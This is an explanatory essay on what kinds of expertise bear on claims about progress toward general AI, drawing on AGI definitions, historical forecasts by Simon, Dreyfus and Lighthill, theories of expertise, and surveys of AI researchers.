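# What expertise is needed to judge claims about progress toward general AI

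## What do claims about progress toward general AI assert, and what kinds of expertise bear on them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. For most of the field's history, an AI system did one job, such as playing chess or reading postcodes on envelopes. Current language models answer questions, write software and work on open problems in mathematics, and several of the companies that build them say AGI is their goal. Researchers, company leaders, engineers, philosophers, forecasters and journalists comment publicly on how close these companies are to AGI and when they will reach it, and the dates they give differ by decades.

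People deciding whether to believe a claim about progress toward general AI usually ask first whether the speaker is an expert. The answer depends on what the claim means. "AI is close to human level" can mean several things, and a person who knows a great deal about one of them may be a beginner in another. For example, a mathematician can confirm that a machine's proof is correct without knowing whether the method behind it will keep improving.

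### Five kinds of claim

A capability claim is about what a system can do now. In May 2026, for example, an AI system refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier, as *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) recounts in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Checking this claim requires a mathematician who knows the relevant field well enough to follow the proof, but hardly any knowledge of how neural networks work. The mathematician should also find out how much people helped the system and how many attempts failed first.

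A score claim is about what a test result means. *A Definition of AGI*, a proposal for measuring general ability, gives the model GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5, its 2025 successor, a score of 57%. Interpreting these scores takes more expertise than comparing them. People who design tests are equipped to judge whether these ones measure the abilities they are meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Judging whether a model had already seen the questions in training requires knowledge of its training data.

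Mechanism claims are about why a method works or why it will stop working. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that large language models have no means of inventing the new premises on which a scientific theory rests. Judging this claim requires understanding how training shapes a model and which experiments would distinguish this explanation from its rivals. It also requires some history of science, because Zahavy's main evidence is how Einstein worked.

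Claims about timing predict when AI will reach some level of ability. They rest partly on technical evidence about trends in computing power, spending, and the cost of each improvement. Turning that evidence into a probability is a separate skill, which people learn by making many forecasts and checking which ones failed.

An effect claim is about what AI will do to work and society. For example, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies that runs up through credit cards (level 7) and electricity (level 8) to the rise of humans (level 10). The experts gave level 8 the highest average probability, 35%. Most of these experts know AI, but the answer depends at least as much on how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology, what the law permits and what customers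 will accept. Economists, lawyers and historians of technology are the experts on those questions.

Everyday talk mixes these claims together. Suppose a headline reads that a model has passed a law exam and will put lawyers out of work within five years. It combines a score, an inference from the score to legal skill, an unstated assumption that the method will keep improving, a date, and a prediction about an industry. An experienced lawyer could judge perhaps two of these with authority.

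### What counts as general

Claims about when AGI will arrive depend especially on what "AGI" means, and people disagree about that. According to Ng (2026), a machine-learning researcher and teacher, the public takes it to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. Specialists have tried to define it more exactly, but in different ways.

One of the most demanding definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote it for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards of human performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful, non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation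 in every sector. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it would replace. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, and the experts' median forecast is 2050.

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its measurements on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from the results of many intelligence tests. The paper uses ten broad domains from the theory, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people to measure each one. The two GPT models tested had very uneven results. They did well in areas that depend on knowledge and were weakest at storing new long-term memories.

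DeepMind co-founder Hassabis uses a third definition, in which AGI is a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "And I mean all". By his definition, the system must be able to come up with a conjecture, not just prove one or solve an equation, and be capable of art on the level of Picasso or Mozart.

Three hypothetical systems show how much these standards differ. The first outperforms nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers at an affordable price, and does the routine work of a good physicist. It could satisfy LEAP without ever having an original idea on Einstein's scale, because the 90th-percentile physicist does not have one either, but Hassabis would not call it AGI. The second is a laboratory system that makes discoveries on that scale but costs a thousand times as much as a physicist, so it would fail LEAP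 on price. The third has the all-round ability of a good university graduate. It would pass under *A Definition of AGI* but fall well short of the other two standards, since no graduate outperforms the best tenth of surgeons' schedulers, tax advisers and translators all at once.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined and how the question is worded. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, corrected and fact-checked it.) They cite a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116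 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so a good part of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on wording would not settle every disagreement.

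### Collins and Evans on kinds of expertise

If different claims call for different knowledge, it would help to be able to describe how much of it a person has. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, proposed a way to do this in 2002. They wanted to treat expertise as something a person possesses, whereas many of their colleagues treated it as a status that other people confer.

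Collins and Evans started from the position of a social researcher who studies a trade or a science, such as plumbing or physics. At first the researcher has no expertise and cannot ask a sensible question. After months or years among plumbers, the researcher asks better questions and can eventually discuss a job as a plumber would, without being able to install a boiler. Collins and Evans call this fluency interactional expertise. The plumbers have contributory expertise, which means they can do the work and add to it.

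Reading alone does not produce interactional expertise, on their account, because much of what specialists know is never published. Collins's favourite illustration comes from gravitational-wave physics, the search for ripples in space caused by violent cosmic events. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had founded the experimental side of the field, published a paper linking his detector's signals to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like any other physics paper, but insiders had stopped believing Weber's results years before, and hardly any of them read it. A diligent reader of AI papers has the same trouble recognising results that practitioners have quietly dismissed.

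Collins had spent more than thirty years among gravitational-wave physicists, and in 2006 he tested the idea on himself with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A physicist in the field set seven questions. One was whether a laser interferometer, the instrument these physicists use, could detect a wave that made a ring of particles swell and shrink without changing its shape. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers. Nine researchers from the field then read both sets and tried to identify the physicist's. Seven could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

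The result is striking, but the experiment was small, with one unusually well-prepared sociologist, nine judges, and conceptual questions that required no calculation. Companion experiments by Collins, Evans and their colleagues lend it some support. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives talking with people who see colour, were hard to tell from colour-seers in written conversation. People without perfect pitch, who have not had the same immersion among those who have it, were found out when they pretended to have it. One would expect this pattern if long exposure to a group's talk is what matters.

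Philosophers in the tradition of Hubert Dreyfus object that skill depends on bodily practice. Someone who has never aligned a mirror or struggled with a failing experiment, they say, has learned the words without what they refer to, and will go wrong as soon as a situation arises that nobody has talked about yet. Collins and Evans reply that this objection would disqualify the practitioners too. A large physics collaboration contains laser specialists, people who build the mirror suspensions and people who analyse data, and few of them have ever done one another's jobs. They coordinate by talking, and peer reviewers regularly judge work they could not have carried out. None of this would be possible if understanding required practice. The reply works well for judging claims, though some faults may come to light only when a person tries to do the work. The written exam is also weaker evidence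 than it was in 2006, because anyone can now get fluent technical answers from a language model, so a modern version would need to be supervised.

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans also count the ability to judge other experts as a kind of expertise. A careful citizen can do some of this without technical knowledge, by noticing that a speaker contradicts himself or stands to gain. Other judgments require technical knowledge, as when a specialist spots a mistake by someone who knows less. Collins and Evans also describe referred expertise, which is experience from one field used in another. The managers who came from particle physics to run LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had never built such a detector, but they knew from experience how large experiments go wrong.

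### Hassabis's two to three years

In October 2026 Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports the forecast along with Hassabis's definition of AGI and his proposed test for it. He would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrives on its own at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

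The forecast rests on a view of what AI can already do. In January Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that nobody had yet solved continual learning, meaning a model's ability to go on learning after its training ends. Heise reports that he compared current AI to a goldfish that can look things up on the internet but does not learn from what it finds. An engineer with access to the newest models can check such remarks fairly quickly, and should, because remarks from early in the year may no longer hold. Outsiders cannot test models that a company has not released. The phrase "all cognitive abilities" is harder to assess. Psychologists and neuroscientists are needed to list those abilities, and each one must then be judged by someone who knows what competent performance looks like.

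Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis as saying that if a system can pass the 1911 test, "that would be AGI". The test needs a model with no later knowledge, and building one is a research project in itself. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), a team of computer scientists and an economic historian, trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Later knowledge kept getting in, partly because scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue entries. Models are usually taught to follow instructions with examples from present-day people or models, so the team had to restrict every answer in its examples to words from the historical source text, plus a short list of function words. Another model, with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified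 who was American president in 1936, despite careful efforts to keep later knowledge out.

A success could therefore be due to a leak, and ruling that out would take someone who knows the archive and the training process. A failure would also be hard to interpret. On an easy set of school science questions, the 1913 model scored 43%, while a modern model little more than half its size scored 77%, and some of that gap may come from the questions' modern wording. The 1913 model was trained on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), all in English, whereas Einstein published in German. An independent researcher trained a model on texts from before 1900 and fed it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta,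 but it mostly imitated the style of old physics writing. Failures by models this small, trained on so little text, are weak evidence of what a leading laboratory could build.

A historian of physics would also object that the cutoff lets the system read Einstein's own best clue, which is a large part of the creative leap. In 1907, Einstein published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and he returned to it in a 1911 paper. A psychologist might add that the test is an odd measure of *general* ability, because almost every human would fail it, and a machine could pass it while being very bad at other tasks, such as running a meeting.

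Hassabis's date also assumes that current methods, or ones within reach, will supply what is missing. Zahavy, a researcher from the laboratory Hassabis co-founded, disagrees, at least about language models by themselves. Zahavy distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, from induction, which extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction, which proposes a new hypothesis to explain observations. Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not have deduced its premises, because premises are by definition not deduced. Zahavy concludes that language models are structurally incapable of the remaining step, abduction, and that models with a physically consistent simulation of the world might manage it.

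An experiment from July 2026 supports the same view. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model inferred a different, faulty law of gravity for each system instead of the one they shared. Yet Mullainathan also called the refutation of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced small new abstractions, even though it drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. One historical case and one specialised model seem weak support for a word like "structurally". Judging this evidence takes knowledge of machine learning and of the philosophy of science, and few people are trained in both.

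Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029. In June he had said three to five years, or mid-2029 to mid-2031, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The far end of his range therefore moved about twenty months closer in four months. An earlier TIME profile gave his estimate as five to ten years, and Kanchwala warns that news outlets disagree about the figures he gave in between. A forecaster would want to know what new evidence prompted the change and how likely Hassabis thinks it is that AGI will arrive within the range. Without a probability, nobody can fairly score his forecast afterwards. Kanchwala also notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has named a similar span, but for AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Because that is a different target, the agreement is weaker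 evidence than it seems.

Other claims concern the consequences of general AI. 澎湃新闻 reports that in June Hassabis described the coming change as ten times the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, a century's transformation in a decade. Economic historians still disagree about how fast output grew during the Industrial Revolution, so the baseline for his comparison is uncertain. He expects people to feel the benefits first in their health. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, planned to start its first human trial by the end of 2026. Clinicians and patients will find out over years whether its drugs work, and better software can only partly shorten that time.

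Hassabis has expertise in more of these areas than most people could. McDowell (2026) traces his path from chess prodigy to video game developer, neuroscientist and Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher. In Collins and Evans's terms, he has contributory expertise in AI and neuroscience, and referred expertise from running a large laboratory, Google DeepMind, though Nolan (2026) reported in August that he had stepped down as its CEO. This does not make him a historian of 1911 physics or a labour economist, and he could be right about how models learn and still be wrong about how fast hospitals change. Sarma and colleagues argue that AGI forecasting as a whole has the same gap because it draws on too few disciplines. They would add econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems.

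## What do degrees, prizes and seniority show about a person's judgement of AI?

The Nobel Prize that Hassabis shared in 2024 was for predicting the shapes of proteins, and it has no bearing on his estimates of when AGI will arrive. Other credentials are just as narrow. A doctorate shows that a few specialists accepted someone's original contribution to one question. A publication record shows that reviewers repeatedly judged such contributions worth publishing. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that made neural networks practical. The citation lists specific results, such as Hinton's on backpropagation (the method for working out how to adjust a network after an error) and LeCun's on networks that recognise images.

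People who have done such work have watched many promising ideas fail, and they can quickly spot a bad technical argument. But examiners and prize juries don't check whether they can predict where the whole field will be in twenty years. Feedback on such forecasts is so slow that a researcher may get it only two or three times in a career. AI is now old enough, though, that anyone can check the early forecasts.

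### Herbert Simon's dates

Herbert Simon was as much an AI insider as almost anyone, although his doctorate was in political science. With Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, he wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. In a November 1957 talk, quoted by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

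None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years late. On a generous reading, the theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. Psychologists did start to borrow ideas from computing, but most of their theories never became programs. The deadline for the 1965 forecast passed in 1985, and the forecast has still not come true.

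Simon was right that digital computers would one day win at chess and prove new theorems, which many clever people denied, but his dates were far too early. He and Newell won the Turing Award in 1975, eight years after the first deadline passed. The jury was rewarding them for changing how people programmed computers and how psychologists thought about thinking. They deserved the award, and Simon's missed dates did not make that work less valuable.

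### What Dreyfus saw and what he missed

Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT and did not build AI systems. In much of his paper, which the RAND Corporation published, he checked claims in ways that required no technical training. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had overlooked for 2,000 years. Dreyfus looked up the proof, which shows that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Historians attribute it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced a program that played chess, and in its last official game, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were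 not doing this three years later.

Dreyfus then tried to explain the failures by arguing that people rely on three abilities that no digital program can have: a background awareness of things they are not attending to, a sense of what is essential in a problem, and a tolerance for ambiguity. He sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on these abilities. He thought machines could handle rote association and simple formal tasks, such as draughts and elementary logic, but that chess and Go were mostly beyond them and everyday language entirely so. He concluded that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

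For the next two decades the pessimism looked sound, especially about translation, on which American government agencies had already spent about $16 million. But digital computers later won at chess and Go, and they now translate and converse fluently. The best defence of Dreyfus is that he approvingly quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with patterns and vague similarities, which describes a neural network fairly well. However, Dreyfus also insisted that such a machine could not be a digital computer, and neural networks run on digital chips.

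Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, identified the mistake at the time. Papert (1968) wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that when one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem was unsolvable and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Noticing this required knowing how programs work. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction.

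Papert also attacked Dreyfus's right to an opinion. He wrote that Dreyfus "knows nothing about the technical issues" and rated his reasons below those of a maiden Aunt Agatha, who at least honestly objected that machines do not love or make jokes. He argued that AI only looked stagnant to amateurs. The pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes, whereas the engineers who design supersonic airliners each work on a small technical problem, which an onlooker could mistake for a lack of progress. That was a fair point about how sciences mature. But Papert also claimed that Simon could more fairly be accused of underestimating AI in public than of overselling it. He wrote this in January 1968, two months after the deadline for a machine chess champion had passed, and Dreyfus did not need to understand algorithms to see that it had been missed.

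### Lighthill's two months

As applications for AI funding increased, Britain's Science Research Council wanted an assessment from someone outside the field. It chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, contains his survey and replies from other scientists. He described the survey as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and of talking and writing to researchers.

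Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and a middle category of general-purpose robots and problem solvers that was supposed to connect them. He thought the middle category was failing, chiefly because of the combinatorial explosion. In chess, for example, a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks six moves ahead has 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to search. In draughts, with about seven legal moves, the same search covers about 118,000. Programs could handle the explosion only when their programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about the problem, so Lighthill attributed the intelligence to the programmers.

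James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, expected progress in specialised areas. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought broad systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill was right, and because he refused to speculate beyond 2000, he also avoided Dreyfus's error of treating a current difficulty as permanent.

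Lighthill was less accurate on the details. He thought that reading handwritten characters was completely out of reach, but in the 1990s banks were using LeCun's neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He thought machines could learn to recognise speech only with tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He also predicted that AI would split into separate fields, each attached to its own application. That partly happened, but general learning methods later reunited them.

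John McCarthy, who had named the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He introduced Lighthill as "a famous hydrodynamicist" and noted that the survey did not cite any specific papers, but most of his review addresses Lighthill's arguments. He objected that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main scientific purpose, which was to study how to represent information and solve problems, regardless of who or what solves them. He also corrected Lighthill's view that a chess program's skill lay in the formula that scores positions. Experiments had shown that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more.

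McCarthy then criticised his own field. He said researchers would get a computer to do something new and publish the result without explaining how the program worked. He also said inventors of supposedly general problem-solving schemes had wrongly predicted when computers would reach particular goals. He judged AI "only moderately successful", which is not very far from Lighthill's verdict. McCarthy's own forecasts were no better than Simon's. He bet £250 that computer chess would reach a certain standard by 1978, and lost to the chess master David Levy. He also thought that programs would probably need to recognise the patterns human players call ideas to play at master level, but they reached that level in the 1980s mainly by searching faster.

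By then Lighthill's survey had damaged British academics' and funders' confidence in AI, and the damage lasted almost a decade. In both disputes the outsiders were better at comparing promises with results than at explaining what could never work. The insiders caught real technical errors, but this skill did not help them predict dates accurately. Two disputes are a small sample, and people remember these partly because the forecasts failed so badly.

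### Three laureates with one prize

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a better test because their credentials are so similar. They shared an award for overlapping work, and LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton. If distinction in machine learning led people to the right view of AI's future, they should roughly agree.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In August 2025 he told CNN that AGI would probably take between five and twenty years, down from his earlier estimate of thirty to fifty. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. In December 2025 he told CNN that he was probably more worried than before, because AI had advanced faster than he had expected.

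Bengio shares the alarm but has become more hopeful about a remedy. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. That month he and Hinton signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports building it. Bengio had launched LawZero that June, a non-profit laboratory that aims to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that this line of research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

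LeCun did not sign. In 2024 he had called the idea that AI threatens human survival "complete B.S." He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that large language models are "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He had just left Meta to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave. His business depends on his being right about language models, much as LawZero's work depends on the danger being real.

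Because the laureates disagree, a speaker who cites one of them has mostly chosen a conclusion. Counting heads does not help much either, since two to one is a thin majority, and Hinton and Bengio have long discussed these questions with each other. It is more useful to look at what they disagree about. Their timelines are closer than they sound. In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, with a real possibility of much longer, which overlaps with Hinton's range. They disagree about whether people could control such a system, but that is partly a question about institutions and human behaviour, and they did not win the prize for work on either. They also disagree about whether today's methods will lead to human-level AI. That question is much closer to their prize-winning work, so their disagreement suggests that the available evidence does not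 settle it.

They agree that human-level AI is possible and may well come within a few decades. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of their opinions, because they have no wish to agree with each other. But the leading insiders of the 1960s agreed on something similar.

### Ballantyne on trespassing

Papert and McCarthy were both complaining about what the philosopher Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls epistemic trespassers, people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Expertise in this sense is separate from the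 standing that comes with a title, and an expert can still be wrong, as Isaac Newton was about a good deal of physics.

Trespassing is most common on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which draw on evidence or skills from several fields. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, because palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have part of the answer. Experts from one field who realise they are facing such a question should become less confident unless they have a good defence, such as showing that the other fields have nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over.

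Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed. If somebody's evidence were conclusive, for instance, it would be odd for other experts to still be arguing. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys fired air guns at a target under water, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed its depth. But the new task depended on the principle they had learned. Attempts to move skills between fields often fail, and Ballantyne cites research suggesting that people who fail tend not to notice.

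The date of AGI is a thoroughly hybridized question. By Ballantyne's standard, an AI researcher trespasses when forecasting unemployment, and an economist trespasses when forecasting what larger models will be able to do. His argument is therefore of little use for silencing outsiders, as Papert wanted to do with Dreyfus, because it applies to insiders too. It supports lower confidence for everyone. Ballantyne says people can avoid trespassing by learning the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or by making conditional claims. For example, an AI researcher can say what models will do if spending on computing keeps growing at its present rate, and leave it to economists to say whether it will.

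In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. A field that decides who counts as an expert can also protect its own mistakes. In 1968, excluding outsiders would have meant ignoring the person who had noticed the missed deadlines. The position the philosophers Levy and Varley take in *Mind the guardrails* seems about right. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but also need a good sense of when to defer and to whom. Lighthill, who consulted about fifty people, many of them AI researchers, came closer to this than Dreyfus did.

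### Karnofsky on the missing field

Ballantyne's advice assumes that some field, or combination of fields, has the expertise that a trespasser lacks. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, denied this for the question of when AI will transform the world. His *AI Timelines* (2021) divides the question into parts that need different disciplines, and no job or degree covers them all. Comparing AI models with brains takes neuroscience, estimating the cost of training a very large model takes curve-fitting, and judging whether economic growth could become explosive takes economic history.

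He rejected leaving the matter to AI researchers, which he compared to asking companies that develop solar panels or extract oil to forecast climate change. Developers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting its effects. He also doubted that the subject suits a university department, since political scientists study how governments and voters interact, which is different from predicting elections.

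This argument about credentials is hard to fault, but it doesn't settle how much to believe Karnofsky's own numbers. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, relying largely on reports that his foundation had produced. He sent most of them to outside specialists. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two, and found the probabilities reasonable in light of the reports. But a reviewer who approves the economics in one report has not approved the combined forecast, and nobody is trained to assess such a forecast. Karnofsky conceded that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but thought people should act on it anyway because waiting for a consensus could take too long. The risk of waiting too long is a reason to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that transformative AI will arrive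 by a particular date.

The gap has narrowed since 2021, because standing panels such as LEAP now collect forecasts and will be able to score them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in the first post of her Substack that in 2016 one writer needed 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Such a figure no longer seems bold. But there is still no qualification in judging AI progress, so a forecaster's record has to provide the evidence of expertise that a degree provides in other fields.

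### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree. He has probably spent more time thinking about the risk of an AI catastrophe than anyone else, and he did as much as anyone to persuade others to take it seriously. He believes that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Some people dismiss him because he lacks credentials. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, considers this a mistake and looks at Yudkowsky's past predictions instead.

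In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a scenario in which a few programmers in a basement, with one deep insight and little computing power, create an AI that rewrites itself and rapidly becomes far more capable. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to be dramatic and overconfident, and that people should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

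Garfinkel admitted that he had picked Yudkowsky's bad predictions, which limits what they can show. A fair assessment would score all of Yudkowsky's forecasts, and those of the people his readers would follow instead. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that people who open up a new subject will get many things wrong, and that cautious people have clean records largely because they never made a big claim. Garfinkel replied that someone can have original ideas without having reliable probabilities.

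Their exchange was about what deference is for. Ngo thought that original thinkers are valuable because they show others which arguments to take seriously, and that readers can discount their overconfidence. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, answered that the exact probabilities matter a great deal to people making decisions. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should value preventing deadly pandemics at about a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without that risk, because the work helps only if AI does not kill everyone first. Someone who is 50% sure should value it at half. A funder can still do well by taking up Yudkowsky's questions, but adopting his certainty as well will lead them to stop funding almost everything else.

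The same test works on people with prizes. Simon's record on forecasts for dates up to 1967 was at least as bad as Yudkowsky's. That record, available by 1970, was a better guide to the reliability of his forecast for 1985 than the Turing Award he won in 1975.

### Following the majority of researchers

A non-specialist might reasonably prefer to believe whatever most published AI researchers believe, rather than rely on any individual. Researchers understand the technology, averaging their views cancels out some individual errors, and the rule stops people from choosing the expert they already agree with. However, averaging does not remove errors that researchers share. According to Lighthill, the most inflated early predictions went well beyond what most AI workers expected, so following the majority would have helped. But he also found that most of those workers had themselves been too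 hopeful.

The other difficulty is that there is often no majority. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the source of the 2047 and 2116 dates that Sarma and colleagues cite, had replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. When asked about the argument that progress will become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research, 29% of respondents thought it likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest put it near even. But 86% agreed that making AI pursue the right goals is a real problem of at least moderate importance. The rule therefore gives guidance on the importance of that problem, but hardly any on whether progress will speed up.

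AI Impacts tested whether listening only to the most senior researchers gives a clearer signal on one question: how likely human-level AI is to have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The table shows the share of each group that put the chance at 5% or more.

| Respondents | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
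| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Widely cited researchers are about as worried about AI as others, while those with long careers are somewhat less worried. Veterans may have seen more alarms come to nothing, or formed their views when AI was weaker, but the survey cannot separate these explanations. The most senior group is probably small, so part of the gap may be chance. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond, so the highly cited researchers who replied may not be typical.

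These figures concern danger. Katja Grace and her colleagues examined dates in the 2016 version of the survey and found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task. The region where researchers had studied did predict it, with a median forecast of 30 years among those with a first degree from Asia and 74 years among those with one from North America.

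## How does skill in building AI systems differ from understanding why they work?

The researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey may include both people who have proved theorems about learning and people who have trained chatbots. Many technical people who comment on AI in public have done neither. They use models every day or build products with them, and they learn different things from that work than theorists and model trainers learn from theirs.

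### Four kinds of technical person

A skilled user works with AI constantly, often to write software, and has a good sense of which requests succeed. They can check many capability claims in an afternoon by trying the task. But users see only the model's output, so they can't tell whether it worked out an answer or was trained on a near copy of the question.

An engineer who builds products on existing models runs them thousands of times on real customers' work. The engineer learns how often a model fails, what the consequences are, and how much checking and ordinary software a dependable product needs. This experience makes the engineer a good judge of whether today's AI can run a customer-service desk. But most such engineers rent their models from another company and know little more than a user about how that company trained them.

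Engineers who train models choose the data, decide how strongly the network should adjust after each error, and fix training runs that go wrong. They can check whether test questions leaked into the training data, and whether a gain came from a new idea or just from more computing power. Only a few companies train the largest models, and they publish little of what they learn. These engineers have what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, but a person can have plenty of it without knowing why the training methods work.

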